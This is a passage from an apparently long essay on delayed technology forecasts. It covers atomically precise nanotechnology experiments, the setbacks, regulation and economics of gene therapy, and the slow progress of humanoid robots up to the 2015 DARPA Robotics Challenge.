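The products now called nanotechnology work on other principles, in which manufacturers set the conditions and the atoms or molecules arrange themselves. Quantum dots are crystals that glow in a colour set by their size, with smaller ones giving bluer light. Manufacturers grow them in solution by the trillion and stop the growth when the crystals reach the desired size. Lipid nanoparticles, which carry the RNA in mRNA vaccines, form when a manufacturer mixes fatty molecules with RNA. One of the fats becomes positively charged in acid, which helps it bind the RNA during mixing. It loses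 the charge in the blood, then regains it inside the cell, where it helps release the RNA.

These products are useful, and vaccines based on lipid nanoparticles saved many lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the Congressional Research Service judged most nanotechnology products on sale in 2015, such as stain-resistant clothing and clear sunscreen, to be "evolutionary". It also cited an estimate that products containing nanotechnology earned $731 billion in 2012. By that measure, the 2002 projection of a trillion-dollar market by 2015 was roughly on course, although the machines that had made nanotechnology famous were no closer to being sold.

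### CBN's experiments

One of the few well-funded attempts at Drexler's kind of nanotechnology came from CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes currency and passports. CBN Nano Technologies was founded in 2017 (Government of Canada, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the government would put C$40 million into a five-year, C$220 million project to commercialise the technology behind atomically precise manufacturing. The company's researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had worked on designs for this kind of nanotechnology for decades.

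Their first problem, which Moriarty had identified, was that chemistry with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope is hard to repeat, because nobody has chosen how the tip's last few atoms are arranged. The microscope passes this sharp tip, which is usually metal, over a surface, close enough for a small current to cross the gap, and makes an image from the changes in that current.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the positions of the tool and the workpiece. They scattered tall, identical molecules on a flat silicon surface and used a silicon chip with a broad, flat end as the probe. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The molecules are also the tools that modify the end of the probe, and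 the operator changes tools by moving the probe over a fresh molecule. In their first test, the team used the molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

Adding atoms came next. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a tool molecule with three legs that stand on the silicon, a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, and went through these steps:

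1. They coated the probe with hydrogen, then used voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive spots side by side.
2. Away from the building site, they removed the tool's iodine cap to expose the reactive carbon.
3. They lined up the tool with the two spots and turned the voltage off, so that only mechanical motion would drive the reaction.
4. They brought the two surfaces together and apart again, going 50 picometres (about half the width of a hydrogen atom) closer each time and taking an image after each approach.
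5. At the right distance, the carbon bonded to the silicon. As the surfaces separated, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over and bonded to the second spot.

The team could then place more pairs nearby, or add a pair to one already in place to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They recorded these results:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
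| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to match | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last step is harder partly because the incoming carbon can react with the neighbouring chain instead of the intended site. That step was attempted only 32 times, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%. In a separate demonstration, the team placed nine pairs of atoms in the shape of an X. The placed pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

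These experiments bear directly on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. According to Future Timeline (2026), a website about future technology, the tool carries the carbon as part of its own structure, so it never has to pick up an atom and drop it. It must still release the carbon, and it usually did, even though calculations show that its bond to the carbon is slightly stronger than the carbon's new bond to the silicon (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts, a unit of energy).

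The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and the two prepared spots. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it released its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and that they could plan no more than about five steps in a row. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened its grip. The new tool never released its carbon. Instead, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Smalley was therefore right that stickiness matters, but chemists can adjust it by changing the tool.

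The results have limits as evidence. CBN wants to sell the technology, has filed patents and treats the underlying data as its own property, so other laboratories cannot easily check the images. The reliability is also far too low for manufacturing. The four rates in the table multiply to 70%, which is the chance of making the eight-atom structure without a mistake. For a build of a hundred steps at 93% each, in which any failure spoils the product, the chance of success is:

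0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007, or about one in 1,400

A hundred such steps would place only 200 atoms, and CBN would need a success rate of 99.3% per step to have an even chance of completing them. For the same chance, a million-step build would need a failure rate below about one in 1.4 million steps.

If the operator could notice and undo every failure, a hundred steps would take only about 108 attempts. CBN's researchers can already notice failures because they take an image after each approach. Blue and colleagues also removed a stray silicon atom left by a failed step, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. Undoing a misplaced carbon pair without damaging the surrounding silicon is likely to be harder.

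The speed problem is further from being solved. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At one atom a second, a generous rate for a microscope that stops to take an image after every approach, placing them would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. One device working at Drexler's million operations a second would still need 1.6 billion years. Building a gram of material in a practical time would therefore take huge numbers of machines, not just faster microscopes, and CBN has not built a machine that can make others.

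CBN is probably ahead of the schedule Moriarty expected. Twelve years into his optimistic estimate of thirty, its researchers have built carbon chains that rise from a surface, though nothing yet that most people would call a solid object. They worked on silicon, as he had recommended. They have made real progress in imaging what they build and in surface chemistry, and have started working on error correction. They have barely begun to work on making larger structures or making them in quantity.

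### Why it took so long

Jones sorts explanations for the slow progress into political, practical and conceptual ones.

Many of Drexler's supporters blame politics for the stall in molecular nanotechnology. They say established scientists feared disruption and steered funding towards conventional materials science. Drexler himself writes that the word "nanotechnology" was "hijacked". Jones doubts this explanation. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong would help a scientist's career, and that disputes among Americans did not bind researchers elsewhere. He also asks why China hasn't built the technology if it is easy.

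His argument is good evidence against a conspiracy, but weaker evidence against neglect. The essay on nanotechnology strategy points out that the first steps toward the technology have few commercial uses, however valuable the last ones might be. Companies and governments everywhere would then have had the same reason not to pursue it, even if nobody was suppressing it.

CBN offers a partial test of whether funding was a bottleneck. Its C$220 million was worth roughly US$170 million at the time, less than half of one per cent of what the US has spent on nanotechnology. With that money, and building on microscope techniques mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, its researchers did things in under ten years that nobody had done before. If a government had funded a similar programme in 2001, these results might well have come a decade earlier, and to that extent funding was a bottleneck.

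However, the same test shows the limits of funding. The five-year project began in 2019 to commercialise the technology, and in 2026 its main products were patterns of fewer than twenty carbon atoms on very cold silicon. This supports the explanation that early proponents underestimated the practical difficulty. Jones listed six practical challenges in 2005 and sees little progress on them since. Most of the remaining obstacles are physical problems of reliability and scale, which would have existed in 2010 too. Even a well-funded programme starting in 2001 would probably not have produced a nanofactory by Kurzweil's date.

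Jones's deeper explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from cells. Drexler took them as proof that molecular machines are possible, then designed machines on the model of ordinary engineering, with gears, motors and conveyor belts. Inside a cell, however, heat constantly jostles everything, surfaces stick together strongly, and water resists motion so much at that scale that a moving part stops almost as soon as nothing pushes it. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and work by changing shape. Jones points out that the more successful attempts at artificial molecular machinery, such as the molecular motors that won Ben Feringa a share of the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry and the DNA structures made in Ned Seeman's field, also borrow from biology.

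This criticism is strongest against Kurzweil's nanobots, which would have to work in warm blood, and weaker against a sealed, dry factory. CBN's results count somewhat against it, since a stiff, mechanical approach did form the intended bonds. But the researchers avoided most of the jostling by working at 4 kelvin, and their silicon-removing tool worked at 77 kelvin, which is still about −196 °C. Until somebody repeats the work near room temperature, the conceptual objection remains open for any factory meant to run at that temperature. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he had no specific technical grounds for ruling out the move from soft machines to hard ones, but he could not see how anyone would do it.

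### Whether AI will unblock it

Drexler thinks AI has reopened the path he described in 1981. His plan began with designing proteins, which turned out to be far harder than he had hoped and held up the field for about forty years. He writes that this obstacle has "melted away" with the arrival of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and of generative models that propose new ones. He admits that a long chain of developments remains, through several generations of materials and devices, but he expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage and AI to set the pace.

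The claim about protein design is sound, but designing proteins was only the start of the plan. The next step is to build a protein machine that positions reactive molecules, which nobody had yet demonstrated, according to the essay on nanotechnology strategy. CBN's experience also suggests that design is only part of the difficulty. Better simulation would have helped its researchers, who could not calculate which of two nearly equal bonds would break. They found out through hundreds of slow trials in a cold microscope, and an AI that designed better tools would still have to wait for such trials.

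The essay estimates a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, and a 1–2% chance that it does so before AI transforms the economy. By these rough guesses, most of the chance of getting it by 2040 depends on AI.

Jones doubts that AI will be enough. He writes that a burst of machine intelligence might plausibly end the delay if politics had caused it, but that it is unclear AI would help if the cause was a mistaken idea of how machines should work at the molecular scale. In that case, much depends on which machines people ask the AI to design. Protein-design programs might lead engineers to Drexler's factories made of rigid parts, but they are at least as well suited to the soft, water-based machines that Jones prefers.

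## Gene therapy

Gene therapy arrived more than a decade later than its leading researchers expected. It treats a disease by changing the genes in some of a patient's cells, most simply by adding a working copy of a faulty gene. Scientists could make working copies of genes by the 1980s, but getting them into enough of the right cells without harming the patient took much longer.

### How a vector delivers a gene

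A vector, usually a modified virus, carries the gene into a cell. A virus reproduces by putting its genes into a cell, which then reads them as it reads its own. Engineers remove some or all of the virus's genes so that it cannot multiply, and put the therapeutic gene in their place. The vector enters the cell and releases the gene, and the cell starts to make the missing protein.

A retrovirus splices the gene into the cell's own chromosomes, so every descendant of that cell inherits it. Adenoviruses, which cause colds, and the smaller adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) mostly leave the gene loose in the nucleus, so the effect fades if the cells keep dividing. These viruses therefore suit tissues whose cells rarely divide, such as the retina.

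Scientific American's *Overcoming the Obstacles to Gene Therapy* (1997) describes two ways to use a vector. In the *ex vivo* approach, the more common one at the time, doctors remove cells from the patient, add the gene in a laboratory and return the cells. This works well for blood-forming cells from the bone marrow. In the *in vivo* approach, doctors put the vector directly into the patient. They have little choice but to do this for organs such as the liver or the brain, but it exposes the patient's immune system to trillions of virus particles at once.

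### What researchers expected in 2000

W. French Anderson, who ran a famous early trial in 1990, called gene therapy "the fourth medical revolution" in the 1 January 2000 issue of *Newsweek*, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. The next month another pioneer, Theodore Friedmann, told a scientific meeting in Washington, "We are on the verge of therapeutic efficacy." MIT Technology Review's 2006 history, *The Glimmering Promise of Gene Therapy*, reports that he had in mind a treatment for haemophilia B, a disorder in which the blood lacks a clotting protein, and a trial in Paris on boys born without a working immune system.

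According to the Progress Educational Trust, Francis Collins, who led the US government's genome institute, said in 2001 that it could be possible by 2020 to alter the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos safely. He said he hoped nobody would do it for a long time.

The field's record gave little support for such confidence. In the mid-1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, and companies were thought to be spending a similar amount, but no peer-reviewed journal had reported a success in a human patient. A panel that the NIH convened in 1995 concluded that researchers had oversold the field. Anderson had announced that his trial cured two girls with an immune deficiency, but doctors had also been giving them the missing enzyme by injection. Inder Verma, a molecular biologist at the Salk Institute, told MIT Technology Review that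 the added gene never produced any of the enzyme.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which the liver lacks an enzyme it needs to clear ammonia from the blood. He controlled the disease with diet and pills. The University of Pennsylvania was testing the safety of a gene therapy meant for babies with the severe form, and he volunteered to help them.

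The researchers gave their 18 patients rising doses of an adenovirus that carried the OTC gene. On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger received the highest dose, 38 trillion particles, through the artery that feeds the liver. Within a day he had a severe immune reaction that caused several organs to fail, and he died on 17 September.

A second patient received the same dose and recovered. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment on blood taken from Gelsinger before the treatment. When researchers mixed the blood with the vector and added immune cells, the cells released unusually large amounts of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal. His blood may have contained antibodies from an earlier infection with a similar virus, but the exact reason for his reaction is still unknown.

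The treatment also did not work. In mice it had restored 80–90% of normal enzyme activity, but in the patients the vector reached only about 1% of liver cells, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*. Two monkeys given a stronger treatment had died of similar liver damage. That was an accurate warning, but the consent form did not mention any monkey deaths.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, found that the researchers could not prove that any of the volunteers had met the trial's entry criteria. James Wilson, who ran the institute, held stock in a company that helped fund it. On 21 January 2000 the FDA placed all of the institute's gene therapy trials on clinical hold, an order that stops trials until the researchers have dealt with the regulator's concerns. In a 2005 settlement with the Department of Justice,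 Wilson agreed not to lead any FDA-regulated trial for five years.

### Leukaemia in Paris and London

The Paris trial treated boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), which kills most untreated children in their first year. Alain Fischer's team took blood-forming cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the gene he lacked, and returned the cells. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* reports that nine of eleven children gained an almost normal immune system. Within about six years, four of the nine had developed leukaemia. A fifth case followed in a similar trial in London. Haseltine's *Gene Therapy, DNA's Past, RNA's Future* gives a total of twenty patients in the two trials, so one in four developed leukaemia. One of the five children died, and the others went into remission.

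The cancers were caused by the feature that had made retroviruses attractive, their ability to insert a gene into the chromosomes. The insertion site is unpredictable, and the two ends of a retrovirus contain enhancers, stretches of DNA that make nearby genes more active. In four of the five children, the retrovirus had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause leukaemia when it is too active in immature blood cells, and the enhancer switched it on. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* adds that the cells also needed further mutations, which helps to explain why the cancers took years to appear. Each child had received a great many altered cells, with the gene in a different place in almost every one, so even a rare harmful insertion was likely to occur in some of them.

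The French authorities suspended the trial after the first cases. In early 2003 the FDA put about 30 American gene therapy trials on hold, roughly 15% of those then under way, because they used the same kind of virus.

### Safer vectors and the first approvals

Verma later said that the field had underestimated viruses, which had taken billions of years to adapt to living in humans, while "we were hoping to do it in a five-year grant cycle". Much of the work of the 2000s went into changing the vectors. For cells treated outside the body, researchers cut the enhancers out of the virus's ends, and many switched to lentiviruses, a group of retroviruses that tend to insert themselves in less dangerous places. For treatment inside the body, they moved from adenoviruses to AAVs, which provoke a weaker immune response.

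AAVs also had problems in the haemophilia B trial that had impressed Friedmann. Avigen, the company behind the trial, pulled out in 2004 after two of seven patients showed slightly raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. Researchers later found that the immune system was attacking the treated liver cells. By 2011 a British and American team had shown that a short course of steroids could control the attack.

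The FDA approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. Biocompare, a website for laboratory scientists, lists the approval dates of the AAV treatments in this table.

| Therapy | FDA approval | Disease | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxturna | December 2017 | An inherited form of blindness | AAV under the retina |
| Zolgensma | May 2019 | Spinal muscular atrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants | AAV into the blood |
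| Hemgenix | November 2022 | Haemophilia B | AAV into the blood, aimed at the liver |
| Elevidys | June 2023 | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | High-dose AAV into the blood |
| Casgevy | December 2023 | Sickle cell disease | Gene editing outside the body |
| Kresladi | March 2026 | A severe inherited immune deficiency | Lentivirus outside the body |

Casgevy was the first approved medicine to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA leads a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA. In Casgevy, the cut disables a stretch of DNA that keeps fetal haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein babies make before birth, turned off. The patient's blood cells then make fetal haemoglobin again, and it carries oxygen in place of the faulty adult form.

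Base editing is a newer method that changes one letter of DNA to another without cutting both strands. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used it on a baby, known as KJ, whose rare mutation stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, much as Gelsinger's had. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* reports that scientists designed and made the treatment for him alone in a few months, and that it appeared to be safe and to work as intended. They delivered it in fatty particles like those in mRNA vaccines. These provoke less lasting immunity than a virus, so the doctors could give him more than one dose. But he is one patient, and his doctors did not take a liver sample to count how many cells they had corrected.

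### How late it was

Friedmann set no date, but his phrase suggests a few years. A more generous reading would allow ten, the time Luxturna took to get from its first patients in 2007 to approval. By that standard, a treatment for haemophilia B was due by 2010. Hemgenix was approved nearly thirteen years after that, and almost 23 years after Friedmann spoke. In March 2026 Ultragenyx reported that an AAV treatment for OTC deficiency had lowered patients' ammonia levels in a late-stage trial, more than 26 years after Gelsinger died in a trial for the same disease.

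European regulators were a little quicker and approved a gene therapy called Glybera in 2012. It had almost no buyers, and its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

Later forecasts were more accurate about dates than about prices. Scientific American's *Gene Therapies Will Cure Many a Disease*, written in 2013 as a look back from 2063, described a haemophilia B treatment going on sale in 2016 for $30,000. Approval came six years later, in 2022. Pfizer began selling a rival treatment, Beqvez, in 2024 at a list price of $3.5 million, more than a hundred times the article's figure.

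Collins's forecast that altering embryos would be shown to be safe by 2020 did not come true, and nobody has shown it since. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

### The second slowdown

Muscle makes up a large part of the body, so a vector for a muscle disease has to reach a huge number of cells. The dose of Elevidys is about 130 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, roughly 200 times what Gelsinger received per kilogram, although the virus is milder. In 2025 two Duchenne patients died of liver failure after taking Elevidys. A 51-year-old man then died in an early trial of another product from the same company, Sarepta Therapeutics. That product used the same type of AAV to treat a different muscle disease. Biocompare mistakenly counts him as a third Elevidys patient.

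In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company at first refused, then paused all US shipments on 22 July. Six days later the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could still walk, and the approval now covers only patients aged four and over who can walk.

It is uncertain how much Elevidys helps patients. Sarepta's three-year results show at least 70% less decline on two tests of movement than in a comparison group from outside the trial (Pinchbeck, 2026, *Long-term follow-up data and clinical holds define the start of 2026*). The trial had missed its main goal after one year, when it still had a placebo group. Families and doctors wanted the drug anyway, and its sales rose in 2025.

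In January 2026 the FDA also put two trials by the company Regenxbio on hold after doctors found a brain tumour in a patient who had received an AAV treatment about four years earlier. It had earlier paused two trials of a CRISPR treatment by Intellia Therapeutics after a patient suffered severe liver damage. It lifted one of those holds after about three months, once the company had agreed to closer liver monitoring.

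The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, reported in November 2025 that Pfizer, Vertex, BioMarin and Biogen had left AAV gene therapy, and that venture capital investment in gene therapy had fallen more than 80% from its peak in 2020–21. The magazine attributes the fall in investment to deaths in trials, but that can be only part of the explanation, because 2020–21 was a boom for the whole biotechnology industry and interest rates rose sharply afterwards.

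Some of the companies that stayed have run out of money. *Caribou to halt CAR-T work, lay off staff amid 'challenging' funding climate* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Caribou Biosciences stopped work in October 2026 on a lymphoma treatment made from donors' immune cells. The treatment was ready for late-stage testing, but the company could not raise the money to run the tests.

### Selling a cure once

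A company that sells a one-time cure is paid once per patient, whereas a daily pill can bring in money from the same patient for decades. After the company has treated the people who already have the disease, it can sell the cure only to those newly born with it or newly diagnosed.

Most diseases that a single added gene can treat are rare, while common illnesses usually involve many genes. If a company spends $1 billion developing a treatment for a disease with 500 eligible patients, it has to charge $2 million per patient just to recover the cost. An insurer has to pay that in a single year, but the savings come over a lifetime and may go to a later insurer. The high doses of vector needed to reach enough cells are also expensive to produce.

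Some gene therapies also have good competitors. People with haemophilia can already control their bleeding with regular injections. Pfizer dropped Beqvez just over a year after its approval, citing low demand, and focused on an antibody for the same disease. BioMarin withdrew its haemophilia A therapy, Roctavian, after slow sales. Both products worked well enough to win approval but lost the market to a rival technology, as Iridium did to ordinary mobile phones.

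Most of the best-selling cell and gene therapies treat cancer, a use that gene therapy's promoters did not emphasise in 2000. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026) lists five cell and gene therapies that each sold more than $1 billion in 2025. Three are cancer treatments in which technicians add a gene to a patient's own immune cells so that the cells attack the tumour. The other two, Zolgensma and Elevidys, treat inherited diseases.

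These economics were foreseeable by 2006, when MIT Technology Review pointed out that most single-gene diseases are rare, that each is almost a new research problem, and that the cost per cure would stay enormous even if the science worked.

### The position in late 2026

By mid-2026 the FDA had approved a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, including one from Regeneron for a form of deafness, according to BioPharma Dive. Intellia's CRISPR treatment, which edits liver cells inside the body to treat a rare swelling disorder, succeeded in a late-stage trial. Gardner (2026), in *Beam’s base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial*, reports that Beam Therapeutics could apply by the end of the year for FDA approval of its sickle cell treatment. It would be the first application for a base-editing medicine.

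The FDA is also trying to make treatments like KJ's possible for more than one child at a time. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) describes the first step, a draft "plausible mechanism" framework published in February. It applies to diseases too rare for a randomised trial. The developer must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault that clearly leads to the disease and aim the treatment at or near that fault. In some cases the first study in humans could also serve as the main evidence for approval.

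A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed on 27 October. People with the same disease often have different mutations, and a separate application for each mutation could cost more than the treatment would ever earn. Under the proposal, as MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains, one application could cover many versions:

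1. The developer defines in advance which parts of the treatment may change, such as the guide RNA that finds the mutation.
2. The FDA approves the treatment within those limits.
3. To add a version for a new mutation, the developer can rely on earlier patients' results and laboratory tests, without a new clinical trial.
4. The developer still has to check each new guide for edits in the wrong place.

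Neither draft is binding. The second leaves open whether laboratory results will reliably predict what happens in patients. The FDA does not control what insurers will pay. Researchers in Philadelphia who tested a similar editing method against the February framework found its manufacturing requirements hard to meet, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine.

### What biology, regulation and money each cost

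Haemophilia B is the best case for separating the causes of delay, because Friedmann named it and an approved treatment followed. The delay was about thirteen years, counting from the generous deadline of 2010. The causes overlapped, so any division of the delay among them is a rough judgement.

Biology probably accounts for nine or ten of those years. Avigen stopped in 2004 because of an immune reaction that nobody understood, and researchers did not show that doctors could control it until about 2011. They then needed several more years to improve the vector and the gene it carried. The bottleneck was mainly conceptual, because researchers had relied on animals in which the treatment worked and did not know how a human immune system would respond.

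A shortage of money probably delayed gene therapy by two or three years. It cannot explain the early failures, because funding was plentiful in the 1990s and paid for hundreds of trials that produced no cures. After 2000, investors were wary, and Avigen had no obvious successor. Since 2021, a shortage of money has probably become the main obstacle for treatments that already work but have few patients. The approvals in the table do not show this effect, because companies never finish the affected products.

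Regulation probably delayed haemophilia gene therapy by a year or less. It delayed some other projects longer, including those at Wilson's institute, but the ban stopped Wilson from leading trials, not from doing laboratory work. His laboratory went on to discover the type of AAV that Zolgensma uses.

### Did regulation cause the delay or respond to harm?

People who blame regulation can point out that the FDA's 2003 holds stopped trials in which no patient had fallen ill. Delay also harms patients. In the Paris trial, nine of eleven boys with a deadly disease gained a working immune system, and most of those who developed leukaemia survived it. A family without a matched bone marrow donor might reasonably have accepted that risk. The FDA has conceded part of the case. In a June 2026 press release, Vijay Kumar, a senior FDA official, said that cost barriers had "historically slowed access"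 to these treatments, and that letting developers reuse earlier data would lower them. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, complains that in early 2026 the agency rejected or delayed several products after appearing to go back on earlier agreements with their makers.

There is also a case against blaming regulation for the stall. In both early disasters the harm came before the regulatory response, and before Gelsinger's death the rules had been too weak to catch the problems inspectors found afterwards. *Curative gene therapies for rare diseases*, a 2020 review, concludes that the techniques and regulation of the 1990s were insufficient, and that regulatory questions "have not hindered critical development".

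The Paris trial resumed in 2004 but stopped again in early 2005 after a third child developed leukaemia. Permission to continue did not help because the vector was still dangerous, and a new trial with a redesigned vector began only in 2010. If American rules had been the main obstacle, countries with different rules should have been far ahead. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, but it never caught on elsewhere. Europe was five years ahead of the United States, but almost nobody bought its product.

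For the years up to about 2017, the evidence mostly supports the view that regulators responded to harm. That view has less support in personalised gene editing, where scientists can now design a treatment in months. The FDA cleared KJ's treatment for use in one patient within about a week, but it had no practical way to approve a product that changes with every patient. Until the FDA finalises a way to do so, each child with a different mutation depends on a hospital willing to start almost from the beginning.

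## Humanoid robots and driverless vehicles

Several governments and companies were more optimistic about humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots than RAND was in 2006, partly because they had seen a robot walk. Driverless vehicles also missed their forecasts, but by 2026 they were carrying paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, while humanoids were still mostly in trials, laboratories and shows. Engineers in both fields had to build machines that act safely in places nobody has prepared for them, so comparing the two helps show which difficulties delayed humanoids.

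### The forecasts

In November 2000 the carmaker Honda unveiled ASIMO, a robot 1.2 metres tall that could walk, turn and climb stairs. Honda had worked on walking machines since 1986 and hoped such robots would eventually help people at home, especially those who were old or disabled.

A few weeks earlier, the US Congress had set a goal in its defence act for 2001 that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. Remotely controlled vehicles counted towards the goal, so the Pentagon could have met it without building any that drove themselves. In 2015 the share was close to zero, although the Army had thousands of small remote-controlled robots for jobs such as bomb disposal.

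In 2006 South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication predicted a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. It expected that in 2007 factories would start mass-producing robots that could teach children English and pass on messages.

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, wrote "A Robot in Every Home" for the January 2007 issue of Scientific American. He compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s, when small firms made incompatible machines for hobbyists. He thought shared software and cheaper sensors would help robots spread as personal computers had. He set no date of his own, and he expected most home robots to be specialised devices that looked nothing like people.

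Gates was right about the shape of home robots. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, has kept a public score of technology predictions since 2018. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. These robots do little besides clean floors. Home robots stalled relative to what South Korea's ministry promised.

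### Why walking misled people

Spectators who saw ASIMO climb stairs wrongly guessed that it could also open a door and pick up a toy, which would be a safe guess about a child who climbed an unfamiliar staircase. Brooks (2023) calls this mistake confusing performance with competence.

ASIMO performed on stages its programmers knew in advance. It kept its balance by planning each step so that the combined force of its weight and momentum fell within the sole of the foot on the ground. This works on a flat floor or on stairs of a known height. At a show in Tokyo in 2006, ASIMO misplaced a foot on a small staircase and fell.

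Later humanoids have danced and turned somersaults. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that their makers perfect these routines for the exact floor and walls of each performance, using reinforcement learning, in which software improves through repeated trial and error. This training does not prepare the robot for changes in its surroundings, such as a towel on the kitchen floor.

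The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already play draughts as well as an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals' senses and movements have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are bad at it.

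Moravec's paradox is a rule of thumb, and a lack of data could also explain it. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, which a computer can learn from, but hardly anyone has recorded what fingers feel as they tie a shoelace. If missing data is the main cause, physical skills should improve quickly once somebody collects it. Moravec's account suggests progress will be harder, though he too expected faster computers to close the gap eventually.

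Several physical problems also sat behind the walking demonstrations:

- **Touch.** The neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a volunteer striking a match before and after he numbed her fingertips. With numb fingers she took several times as long, although she could see the match perfectly well. Most robot hands have little or no sense of touch. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking up jumbled objects, while progress on jointed hands has been very slow.
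- **Actuators.** An electric motor spins fast but pushes weakly, so engineers add gears. Gears multiply the force, but their friction makes the joint stiff, and a stiff joint neither senses a light push nor yields to one.
- **Batteries.** The first ASIMO ran for about half an hour on a charge. At the start of 2026 Brooks still put humanoids' battery life in minutes.
- **Falls.** A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much, and its centre of mass falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with sixteen times the energy. Factory robots must have a red button that cuts the power, but cutting the power to a balancing robot may bring it down on somebody.

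### The 2015 rescue contest

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, many people in Japan asked why ASIMO could not go into the reactor buildings. The first robots to enter were small tracked machines from iRobot, which could take pictures and measure radiation but could not do repairs. In 2012 the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a contest to develop more capable robots.

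The finals took place in California on 5 and 6 June 2015. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, lists eight tasks. A robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task involving a plug or a switch, get past rubble, and climb stairs. Teams had one hour, and their robots had to carry their own batteries. DARPA deliberately degraded the link between each robot and its operators, so that the robot would have to do some things alone. Scientific American published the ranking:

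| Team | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST (South Korea) | 8 | 44 min 28 s |
| IHMC Robotics (US) | 8 | 50 min 26 s |
| Tartan Rescue (US) | 8 | 55 min 15 s |
| NimbRo Rescue (Germany) | 7 | 34 min 0 s |

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, 23 teams competed, 19 scored at least one point and 10 scored more than half the points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. The winner averaged five and a half minutes per task. The contest became best known for films of robots falling over, and Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, described advanced machines that had been unable to work a doorknob.

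The teams did better than the films suggest. In the 2013 trials, tethers caught the robots when they fell and a cable supplied power, yet only three teams scored more than half the points. But DARPA also made the finals easier than it first announced. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight tasks it originally proposed survived unchanged. For example, teams could load their robots into the vehicles before the clock started. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that people also did much of the work remotely.

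KAIST's robot had wheels on its knees, according to Science News, so it could kneel and roll where it did not need to walk. Another team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to avoid failures that would require someone to intervene physically. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* that their software watched for signs of impending catastrophe, stopped the robot, and let a remote supervisor take over. Driverless taxi companies later relied on a similar arrangement.

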